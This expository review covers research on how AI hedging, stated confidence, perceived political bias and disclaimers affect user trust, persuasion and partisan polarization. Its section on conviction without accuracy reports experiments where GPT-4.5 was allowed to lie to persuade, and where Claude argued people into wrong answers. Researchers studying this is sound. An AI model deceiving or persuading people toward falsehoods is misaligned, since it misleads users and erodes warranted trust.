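After accounting for other factors, people in the experiment who thought the AI disagreed with them moved about 25 points further toward its side than people who thought it agreed. Combined with the overall average, this suggests that the first group moved about 27 points and the second about 2. People on opposite sides of a claim must therefore have ended up much closer together.

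Part of this difference is automatic, because someone at 95% who hears "true" can move only 5 points further. Regression to the mean probably explains some of the rest, but Wu and colleagues had no group that answered twice without seeing an AI response, so we can't separate this drift from the AI's effect. The two sides were simply people who disagreed about a trivia question or an opinion, with no party membership to defend.

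Even so, the pattern shows why an answer's persuasiveness is a poor guide to its effect on the gap. Suppose opponents of a $17 minimum wage again start at 90% on the claim that it would cost jobs, supporters start at 20%, and the AI says that it would. The first row below uses the rough averages from Wu's experiment, and the second is invented:

| Answer | Opponents end at | Supporters end at | Gap | Average belief shift |
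|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92% | 47% | 45 | 14.5 |
| Hedged | 85% | 40% | 45 | 7.5 |

The plain answer is almost twice as effective as the hedged one when measured by belief shift. But both reduce the gap from 70 points to 45, because the hedged answer also lowers the confidence of people who already agreed. Wu and colleagues don't report results separately for people who agreed and people who disagreed, so we can't tell from their averages which tone narrowed the gap more.

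They report that beliefs about the factual claims became "more polarized", meaning that people became surer and their answers clustered nearer to 0% and 100%. This is different from issue polarization between groups. Participants also agreed with each other more, as the share on the AI's side, which was always the correct side, rose from 63% to 80%.

The experiment provides limited evidence about graded confidence. None of the AI's answers included a probability, and their tone was unrelated to their chance of error. On factual claims, the hedged answers were always correct, so the hedges were badly underconfident and misled anyone who took them seriously. A calibrated assistant would hedge only when its answer was more likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues didn't compare political groups, and they measured beliefs only immediately after the response.

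The participants may also have been unusually receptive. About 85% had a college degree, and 94% reported at least moderate trust in AI. Tone had much less effect on participants who started with strong beliefs. Many of the people researchers most want to reach on contested questions have such beliefs.

### Hedging right and wrong answers

Wu's experiment couldn't show the main benefit of hedging, which is to warn people that an answer may be wrong, because its AI was always right on factual claims. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this with an AI that was wrong half the time. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI, and the rest saw answers based on real responses from Microsoft's Copilot. The AI never hedged for one group. For the other two it hedged half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but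 it seems to me") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could search the internet.

| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI that never hedged | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced users' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy, compared with no hedging. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. People without any AI were slightly more accurate than everyone else. They had no bad advice to follow, and nearly all of them searched for the answer themselves.

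Kim, Liao and colleagues assigned the hedges at random, so hedges were as common on the AI's correct answers as on its wrong ones. The hedges still raised people's accuracy more when the AI was wrong than they lowered it when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised accuracy from 44% to 52%, and an impersonal hedge raised it from 33% to 48%. When the AI was right, the first-person hedge lowered accuracy from 92% to 89%, and the impersonal hedge lowered it from 95% to 83%.

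These figures give a rough idea of what better calibration could add. If people kept reacting to each kind of answer in the same way, they would be right roughly 71% of the time with an assistant that put impersonal hedges only on its wrong answers, and 58% of the time with one that put them only on its right answers. For first-person hedges, the figures would be 72% and 66%. People might react more strongly to hedges once they learned that hedged answers were more often wrong, which would increase the benefit of calibration.

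The wording also changed why people thought the AI was unsure. Participants who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed them to conflicting evidence or a hard question (52%, compared with 41% for first-person hedges). Those who saw first-person hedges more often attributed them to the AI's own limitations (21%, compared with 7%). If economists' evidence on the minimum wage is mixed, users should conclude that the question is uncertain, but "I'm not sure" may lead them to conclude that the assistant is limited. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

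People can turn to other sources when an AI hedges. After a first-person hedge, 34% of participants said they had based their answer partly on their own internet search, compared with 23% after an answer without one. On a political topic, this could either narrow or widen disagreement. A supporter and an opponent of the minimum wage who both hear "I'm not sure" might look up the same budget report, or each might go to a website that supports their existing view.

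Warnings attached to smaller parts of an answer can have the opposite effect. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares three ways of showing an AI's uncertainty: on individual words or word fragments, on the connections the answer draws, or on the answer as a whole. Marking individual words made people agree with the AI more. Marking connections made people less likely to click links or search the web, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking. Marking connections or the whole answer also made people less confident in their own final answers. This drop in confidence would be relevant to polarization if it also made people hold contested views less firmly, but the experiment tested AI-assisted decisions, not political beliefs.

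### What the model "knows" and what users hear

When a language model answers a question, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Users normally don't see these probabilities, but researchers can convert them into a probability that the chosen answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this internal confidence with the impression people got from the model's words.

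In one study, 301 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o to multiple-choice and trivia questions, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. When the answers came with the models' usual explanations, people's estimates matched the answers' real accuracy much less closely than the models' internal confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, people mostly overestimated how reliable the models were.

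People also had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In random pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the correct answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was a useful guide to their reliability, but their usual explanations conveyed very little of that information.

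In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their answers with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure." Each increase in stated certainty made people more confident in the answer. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that accurately reported its confidence. In these cases, people's estimates matched the answers' accuracy better, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

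People understand simple expressions of confidence well enough to use them, at least when they have no stake in the answer. However, the better-matched wording did not help them answer more multiple-choice questions correctly. Most participants didn't know enough to improve on the model's answer, even when they were right to doubt it, and they picked it 82% of the time. This is less of a problem when the user wants a probability, such as the chance that a policy will eliminate jobs.

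People trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is A." The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Together with Wu's finding that detail makes hedged answers more persuasive, this suggests a trade-off. Reasons let a skeptical user check an estimate, but several paragraphs of them may also lead users to treat a stated 60% as if it were 80%.

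The models in this study are old, and newer models' internal confidence may be better or worse calibrated. The findings about how people react to wording should depend less on the model.

### Conviction without accuracy

If people take confident wording as a sign of reliability, a model that always sounds sure will persuade them whether or not it is reliable. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found some evidence for this in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their main experiment, people took a ten-question quiz while a chat partner tried to steer them toward a correct or incorrect answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding.

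Quiz takers chose the answer that Claude argued for 68% of the time, compared with 60% for human persuaders. Claude's advantage was larger when it argued for the wrong answer (46% versus 35%) than when it argued for the right one (89% versus 85%). Liu and colleagues analyzed the messages and suggest that Claude may have been more persuasive because it expressed more conviction than the human persuaders did.

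This fits the confidence heuristic, but Liu and colleagues didn't randomly vary conviction, and Claude's messages also differed from people's in other ways. In Wu's experiment, which did vary it, emphatic wording had no advantage over plain wording. Claude may have gained more from avoiding hedges than from being emphatic, which would reconcile the two results.

People might learn to discount a confident adviser that keeps getting things wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, which was told to be as persuasive as possible and allowed to lie. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer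 in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation, participants learned the correct answer.

In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant on a question the participant had been unsure about. Participants adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time if it had always been right before, and 61% of the time if it had always been wrong. About 40% would have switched by chance alone, since they were barely confident in their original answers.

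The conversations raised people's average confidence on this last question from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. An assistant trying to express calibrated confidence would instead aim to leave people unsure when they have good reason to be.

When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers in other experiments, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. The researchers treat the two as equally persuasive. When people were given the correct answers as feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 21% of the time and the right one 67%. People can learn from feedback how far to trust an assistant, but apparently not from the conversation alone.

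This is a serious problem for contested questions, because users may never get the feedback. As Jones and colleagues point out, many political and historical disputes have no decisive resolution. If an assistant gives a five-in-six chance that a minimum wage increase will reduce employment, and Congress passes one, economists may still be arguing about the result ten years later. To judge whether the assistant's probabilities are accurate, users would have to rely on its record on other questions or on tests that someone else has run.

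### "Likely" and "70%"

Most of the experiments above used verbal expressions of confidence. Words have a disadvantage when two groups disagree, because each group can interpret the same word as a different probability.

The best evidence comes from research on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that summarizes climate science. Its reports use a fixed vocabulary, in which "very likely" means a chance greater than 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probability they thought the IPCC meant by such terms, and the answers were consistently closer to 50% than the IPCC's definitions. In an earlier American study, people's interpretations also varied with their ideology and their views on climate change.

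Budescu's summary for the IPCC (2016) describes a simple remedy for misreading terms such as "very likely". One group read sentences from the reports along with a table that translated the terms into numbers. Another group read sentences with the number next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The second format brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meanings and helped them distinguish the terms. In the American study, it helped regardless of readers' ideology or environmental views.

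Numbers didn't remove the problem entirely. Even when people saw the figures, only 40% gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, according to a report on this research by Verma, Howgego and Padma for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu suggested that some participants couldn't fully suppress their own views, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for those views.

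A vague confidence word can have the same effect on polarization as an assistant that slightly flatters each side, because each side interprets the word as closer to its own view. Suppose an assistant tells both sides that a $17 minimum wage is "likely" to cost jobs. Opponents, who start out 90% sure that it will, take "likely" to mean 85%, and supporters, who start at 20%, take it to mean 60%. With a trust weight of 0.3, each side moves 30% of the way toward the number it has in mind, so opponents end at 88.5% and supporters at 32%. The gap between them falls from 70 points to 56.5. If both sides had understood the same number, it would have fallen to 49.

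Numerical ranges can leave similar room for interpretation. From "between 0.5 and 1.4 million jobs" alone, a reader can't tell whether the ends of the range are as likely as the middle. *Seeing What You Want to See* (Dieckmann and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews influenced how they filled in this gap. People who were good with numbers or scored well on reasoning tests showed the bias too. It weakened when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

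An assistant could do this in one extra sentence by saying which values in the range are most likely. That might help a user who is reading in good faith but leaning one way without noticing.

Percentages also have drawbacks. Kim, Liao and colleagues note that even experts often misinterpret numerical expressions of uncertainty, and that most people find words more natural. A combination such as "likely, about 70%" keeps the natural wording while limiting how differently two readers can interpret it. Duan, Liu and colleagues, in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, find that language models and people differ in how much confidence they associate with such phrases, so a model's "very likely" may express a different level of confidence from the one a reader infers. Adding a number makes the intended level clear, though the estimate may still be inaccurate.

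### Opposed groups

In an experiment reported in *Dual Effects of Uncertainty Expression in Human-Computer Interaction* (Chen, Zhang and Cao, 2025), 547 people talked with a chatbot about genetically modified (GM) technology, a disputed scientific topic. The chatbot expressed high or low uncertainty, and it either played no role or posed as a journalist, a scientist or an ordinary internet user.

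High uncertainty from the chatbot made people trust its information less, see GM technology as riskier and see fewer benefits in it. It also led to longer conversations with more exchanges, which Chen and colleagues interpret as a sign that people wanted more information. The chatbot's role did not significantly affect trust or perceived risks and benefits.

This result suggests that expressing doubt about whether something is safe may favor the side that is already worried, because "we aren't sure" can sound like a warning. If supporters and opponents of GM crops both became more worried by the same amount, the average would move toward the opponents, but the gap between the two sides would stay the same. Chen and colleagues report averages for all participants together, so it isn't clear whether the two sides moved equally.

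Giving a number could reduce this problem, because it lets an AI express confidence in safety and doubt at the same time. If the AI says "There's a 95% chance that this crop is as safe as the ordinary kind," people learn that some uncertainty remains and how small it is. If they hear only that scientists are uncertain, they have to guess how much.

No published experiment seems to have varied how confident an AI is about political facts and measured whether opposing parties moved closer together. Three recent studies on related questions varied the AI's apparent politics instead of its confidence. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), Republicans, Democrats and independents rated their trust in political headlines before and after checking them with chatbots of different political leanings. Each person checked four headlines with one chatbot and four with a chatbot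 of the opposite leaning, and in a second study people chose which chatbot to use. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) varied how partisan an AI seemed and measured agreement with misconceptions. Kim and colleagues varied the party and stance of bots that claimed to belong to a party, and measured several kinds of polarization.

The missing experiment would not be especially hard to run. Researchers could ask Democrats and Republicans how likely a contested claim is to be true, give everyone the same evidence with a randomly assigned flat verdict, hedge or calibrated percentage, and then ask again. They would need some claims where the evidence favors the Democrats' usual view and some where it favors the Republicans', because the averaging model predicts different results depending on which party hears the answer.

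Suppose the changes in people's estimates have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each person judges one claim. Researchers would then need about 2,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference in how much two kinds of answer narrow the partisan gap. The difference could be much larger if only the side that already leans toward the answer listens. In the earlier example where only opponents listened, it was 15 points, and detecting that would take only about 220 people, fewer than Wu and colleagues recruited.

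## Does an AI lose trust by admitting uncertainty or by seeming partisan?

Someone who asks an AI assistant about the minimum wage has to judge whether it knows enough about labor economics and whether it is being fair. These judgments of *competence* and *impartiality* can easily differ. A supporter of a $17 minimum wage might believe that the assistant has read every study on the subject and still suspect that its developer built it to side with employers. Graded confidence could make the assistant seem fairer but less knowledgeable.

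*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude toward a source under uncertainty, from *reliance*, a choice of behavior. The trust weight in the averaging model is closer to reliance, since it measures how far people shift their beliefs. People can think a source is honest and still discount its claims.

### Ranges, vague warnings and "not sure"

Scientists and officials often worry that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, with four online experiments on 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. In the first experiment, people read a short text containing a number, such as an estimate that 1,484,000 people were unemployed in the UK. Some saw only the number, and others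 also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. The rest read that there was some uncertainty around the estimate and that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

The vague sentence did much more damage than the range. These are the average effects across the four online experiments, in standard deviations, compared with giving the number alone:

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
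| Number with a range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Number with a vague sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |

When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's sense of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. Most readers probably can't tell whether 71,000 people in either direction is a lot. If people react more to the presence of doubt than to its amount, an assistant could lose almost as much trust by saying 95% as by saying 60%. But percentages may be easier to judge, because readers know they run from 0 to 100.

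One experiment used a contested topic, migration from the EU to the UK. Participants read that 101,000 more people had arrived than left in 2017, and some also saw a range of 68,000 to 132,000. The range did not significantly reduce trust in the number, but a vague sentence saying the number was uncertain did. Neither reduced trust in the civil servants responsible for the number.

People with negative views of immigration trusted the number and the civil servants less to begin with, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Admitting uncertainty didn't drive one side away, which is encouraging for graded confidence, but it also didn't win over the more suspicious side.

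Some readers on the BBC site saw that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". They noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did. A follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that a vague statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the information more than a range did. It recommends against replacing a known range with a phrase such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

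All of these studies concern ranges around a measurement, whereas an assistant's 70% is the chance that a claim is true. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons tested advice closer to an assistant's in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), which reports 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants received advice about an uncertain event, made a forecast, and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. They preferred confident advisers to ones who were "not sure", but they did not dislike advice that contained a range, a numerical probability or a statement that one event was more likely than another.

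According to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, most people who chose directly between two advisers picked the one whose advice included uncertainty. People disliked it when advisers who seemed confident added "probably", but this was the one exception to the general pattern. In later studies, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that a confidence interval usually made people more likely to choose an adviser's forecast over their own, though the increase wasn't always significant.

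People seem to mind doubt about an adviser's knowledge more than doubt about the event. A weather forecaster who says "70% chance of rain" may sound more knowledgeable than one who says "I'm not sure." This fits the experiment on medical questions in which first-person hedges led people to blame the AI's limitations. But a forecast is about the future, which people expect to be uncertain. They may be less forgiving when an adviser gives a probability about the past, such as the chance that an earlier minimum wage increase reduced employment, perhaps because they think an expert should know.

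### Humble scientists

*Intellectual humility* is the recognition that one's own beliefs may be wrong and one's evidence limited. Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, tested whether people trust scientists more when they show it. Their five studies had 2,034 participants. In three of them, people read an article about a fictional scientist and rated the scientist's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale:

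| The scientist's topic | Humble | Neutral | Arrogant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatments for long COVID | 6.43 | 6.17 | 5.62 |
| Talking across political divides | 6.46 | 5.98 | 5.33 |
| Plant-rich diets and the climate | 6.28 | Not tested | 5.30 |

Humble scientists did much better than arrogant ones. Their advantage over neutral scientists was smaller, and it was statistically significant only for the scientist who studied political divides. Much of the gap between humble and arrogant scientists therefore seems to be a penalty for arrogance. If the same is true of AI, an assistant may gain more by dropping words like "undoubtedly" than by adding expressions of doubt.

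Humility also affected what people did. Among those who read the humble version of the text about the climate scientist, 36% asked for information about switching to a plant-rich diet, compared with 21% of those who read the arrogant version.

These articles described the scientist's humility, for example through a colleague's remark that she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". An assistant has to show humility in its own answers, so Koetke and colleagues' final study is a closer match. In that study, 679 people read an interview with a scientist who recommended taking a break from social media. In some versions, the scientist showed personal humility, for example by updating a belief. In others, the scientist explained the limits of the research methods or of the results.

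None of these approaches significantly changed how trustworthy the scientist seemed, perhaps because the average rating was already above 6 out of 7. But people believed the research less when the scientist explained its limits. Average belief was 5.39 in the neutral version, 5.32 with personal humility, 5.02 when the scientist discussed limits of the methods, and 4.89 when the scientist discussed limits of the results.

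Someone who learns that a study has weaknesses has a good reason to believe it less, so the drop in belief isn't a true backfire effect, although Koetke and colleagues describe it as backfiring. An assistant that answers "70%, mainly because the studies disagree" similarly discloses a weakness in the evidence. This may make the answer less persuasive without making people think less of the assistant.

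In the first study, liberals saw scientists as more intellectually humble than conservatives did, by almost one standard deviation. The same words from an assistant could therefore sound like ordinary scientific caution to one user and like an expert hiding a bias to another.

### When events test the adviser

Suppose two advisers each make ten forecasts and get seven right. One states 95% confidence every time and the other states 70%. Before the results are in, people who take confidence as a sign of knowledge will prefer the first adviser. Afterward, anyone who kept count would see that the first adviser was wrong three times in ten, although 95% confidence implies being wrong about once in twenty.

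The COVID-19 pandemic may be an example of how confident advice can lose trust over time. In an essay that Big Think republished, psychologists cite polls in which a growing share of Americans said that changing guidelines made them less confident in health officials' recommendations. The psychologists suggest that total confidence may be a poor way to win trust when the science is changing, and that people often trust those who are willing to say "I don't know".

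The polls can't show that people would have trusted officials more if they had been more tentative. The suggestion also seems to conflict with Gaertig and Simmons's finding that people gave lower ratings to advisers who were "not sure". This may be because expressing doubt lowers trust at first and raises it only after events show that other advisers were overconfident. But as Jones, Wong and colleagues point out, many political disputes are never decisively resolved, so an overconfident assistant could remain more trusted.

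### Warnings on chatbots

Most chatbots admit their limits in small print, with a line such as "AI can make mistakes". *AI talking science*, by Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, reports an experiment in which a stronger disclaimer had little effect. In October 2023, 508 people in Germany read a conversation in which a chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some first saw a warning that the chatbot's data sources were unknown, which might lower the quality of its information.

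The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy the chatbot seemed or how credible people found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots predicted their trust much better. Many people may have ignored the disclaimer, since 55% failed a check on whether they had noticed it, but excluding them did not produce a significant effect either.

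In a second experiment, with 1,059 people, Greussing and colleagues attributed the same information either to the chatbot or to a human scientist. Participants rated the scientist 5.64 out of 7 for trustworthiness and the chatbot 5.11. The researchers had expected the chatbot to be trusted more, because many people think of machines as free of personal bias. But participants also saw the scientist as more objective, and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in trust.

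The strong link between ratings of the chatbot's objectivity and trust in it suggests that impartiality may matter a great deal, even on a topic with little political conflict. But the researchers measured both at the same time, and people who like a source tend to rate it highly on everything, so the link doesn't prove that making a chatbot seem fairer would make people trust it more.

More specific warnings do lower trust. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 384 Americans a series of cards about the risks of language models, with examples from health conversations. Another 116 saw only the usual line, "AI can make mistakes", below the chat. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations. The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, and cards about health risks lowered it more than cards about general risks.

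The cards lowered trust most among people who knew little about AI, who otherwise trusted it more than knowledgeable people did. This was an improvement if the less knowledgeable group had trusted AI too much. But overall, the cards did not make participants more confident about when to rely on AI. Participants who knew more about AI gained some confidence, while those who least enjoyed thinking through hard problems lost some.

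A general warning that an AI may be wrong gives people a reason to doubt every answer a little, including the correct ones. Confidence statements on individual answers can show people which ones to doubt, but only if the format helps them spot errors. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, for example, marking uncertain words did not make people better at detecting the AI's errors.

### Which answers seem neutral

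To study perceived partisanship, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 AI models 30 political questions and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that people saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a stronger slant, but Democrats also saw the models of seven of the eight companies as left-leaning.

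For example, a model from Alibaba answered a question about the death penalty by arguing for abolition. It left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and people rated the answer as left-leaning. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it gave strong arguments for both sides and acknowledged uncertainty.

People saw neutral answers like this one as less biased, and Harrison reports that they were more likely to trust them. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025), the neutral answers also expressed more ambivalence, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that the instruction reduced perceived bias most among Republicans.

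This is some evidence that expressing doubt can help an AI seem fair to the people who most suspect it of bias. However, the neutral answers also included more arguments from the other side, and the experiment can't separate the effect of those arguments from the effect of the ambivalence. The topics were mostly questions of value, and on a question of fact, a model could seem neutral by sounding less certain than the evidence warrants. Hall acknowledges that answers that seem neutral may be factually wrong and correct answers may seem biased.

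In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define neutrality more precisely. They look for answers that can't be changed to win more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. Among these, the neutral answer is the one that both sides approve of most equally. For each of 20 issues, they collected ten questions posted on Reddit, generated eight answers to each, and asked 7,434 Americans to rate some of the answers. A score of 0.5 means that people neither agreed nor disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", and 0.75 means that they agreed.

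| Type of answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative view only | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal view only | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok's ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Equal approval isn't enough. The two sides approved of Grok's answers almost equally, but both preferred the answers with a paragraph for each side. Those answers came closest to the definition of neutrality on 60% of the issues.

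When Stray and colleagues asked people whether they approved of an answer, balanced answers scored less than 10% lower than answers that took the person's own side. When they asked whether the answer was fair, the gap was 2% or less. An assistant therefore may not have to flatter its users' politics to keep them, though people who said they approved of a balanced answer in a survey could still choose a more partisan assistant at home.

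Approval fell much more on some questions than it did on average. Conservatives' approval of the balanced answer on abortion was 26% lower than their approval of an answer on their side. Liberals' approval was 14% lower on moving police funding to social services. Some people objected to the other side appearing at all. One wrote that there weren't two sides to the question of school vouchers.

Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to support a carbon tax, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They suspect that having to satisfy opposing sides would also encourage factual accuracy, but they didn't test this. That requirement could instead reduce accuracy if one side dislikes the correct answer.

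*News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes two small studies of a news chatbot built by Shreya Dubey and colleagues. The chatbot offered eight headlines about climate change. Four reflected mainstream science, and four argued against climate action or called climate change a hoax. People with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other people did, both in a study of 177 people grouped by their general conspiracy beliefs and in one of 58 people grouped by their beliefs about climate change.

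Everyone used the same chatbot, so these studies can't show that its balance caused the extra trust. If it did, the chatbot gained that trust through clear false balance, by treating a hoax theory as equal to established science. Dubey also warns that the feature that made the chatbot appealing could legitimize misinformation. Trusting the chatbot didn't make people read more widely. In the first study, people with strong conspiracy beliefs spent less time on the mainstream summaries than on the others.

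A calibrated estimate might avoid this problem. An assistant can describe a skeptic's best argument fairly and then say that the claim has a 2% chance of being true. These studies don't show whether skeptics would still trust the assistant after hearing the number, because the chatbot never gave a verdict.

### Telling people that the AI is on the other side

Besides what people notice in an AI's answers, politicians and commentators can tell them that the AI is biased. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested the effect of such a warning. In December 2025 and January 2026, they recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. For example, some believed that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, or that each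 immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens.

Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4.1. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed the model to persuade them of economists' consensus view without making up evidence. Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- The control group saw no information about the AI.
- One group read a general warning that no AI is perfectly neutral. It said that developers try to reduce bias but that some limitations remain, and it advised people to treat the answers as "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".
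- Another group read that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favored the opposing party, and that its answers might lean the same way.
- The last group read a similar warning about the opposing party, plus facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a photo of him alongside a politician from that party.

The researchers used only true statements about Altman. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had donated to Joe Biden's reelection campaign. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticized the Democratic Party. Critics on either side can therefore make a case against the same assistant without lying.

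On a scale from 0 to 4, agreement with the mistaken belief changed as follows:

| Screen before the conversation | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| No information | −1.20 |
| General warning about bias | About −1.17 |
| Warning of bias toward the other party | −0.93 |
| The same, with facts about Altman | −0.86 |

The strongest warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Full reversals were also less common. In the control group, 34.4% of people went from at least moderate agreement with the belief to rejecting it or accepting the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the warning.

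The effect did not differ significantly between Republicans and Democrats. The researchers also did not detect a different reaction among strong partisans or people who disliked the other party. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but the warnings raised this suspicion in both parties and nearly eliminated the difference.

People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they became more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison think the warning may have made people want to defend their party's side. A simpler possibility is that people argue harder when they have reason to think a source is misleading them. Those who saw the warning also became less willing to let an AI challenge their views again, by 0.2 standard deviations, so the warning could affect future conversations too.

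Of the four screens, the general warning comes closest to an admission of limits. It made almost no difference to persuasion, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about a sixth. This suggests that an assistant can admit it is imperfect without losing much influence, and that people react much more strongly when they believe its errors favor the other party.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the general warning was mild and reassured people that companies were working on the problem. It also came from the researchers and applied to AI as a whole. An assistant that expresses doubt about its own answer gives people a reason to discount that particular answer, so it may lose more influence.

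In the averaging model, cutting persuasion by 28% is like lowering a trust weight from 0.3 to about 0.22. Suppose opponents of the $17 minimum wage again start at 90%, supporters start at 20%, and the assistant's estimate is 70%. With no warnings, the gap between the groups falls from 70 points to 49. If only supporters have heard that the assistant is against them, it falls to about 53. If both groups have heard that the assistant is against them, it falls to about 55. So even after one warning to each group, the gap would narrow by most of the amount it would have without warnings. But real users may hear such warnings for years from politicians they trust, and some may stop asking the assistant.

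### Fact-checkers with a political leaning

If people discount an AI that they believe favors the other party, openly partisan fact-checking bots should have trouble persuading their opponents. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, found otherwise. They built one bot that searched left-leaning news sites and adopted a left-leaning perspective, and another that did the same on the right. Both ran on GPT-5.1 and also consulted fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible.Across the two experiments, one in which people used both bots and one in which they chose, 705 Americans' trust in the headlines changed as follows, on a five-point scale:

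| Headline and the bot's verdict | Used both bots | Chose a bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, "True" | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, "False" | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, "False" | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, "True" | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| True headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The bot's politics mattered only in a narrow case. When people used both bots, a bot that seemed politically distant from them was less effective at raising trust in true headlines that were also far from their politics. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines. The effect was this limited even though most participants had correctly noticed which way each bot leaned.

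The two studies' results could differ because DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people that the AI might mislead them, whereas these participants saw only examples of the news outlets each bot used. The fact-checking bots also answered people's questions, cited sources and were not instructed to argue against anyone's views. And people may hold weaker opinions about a recent headline than about immigration and jobs. An AI may keep much of its influence with the other party if it shows its evidence and nobody has told people to distrust it.

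When people could choose a bot, however, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. In that experiment, liberals and conservatives initially trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press about equally. After the bots correctly labeled these headlines true, conservatives trusted the headlines slightly less than liberals did. The researchers didn't directly test whether the difference had grown, but giving each party its own trusted AI could raise trust on both sides without closing the gap.

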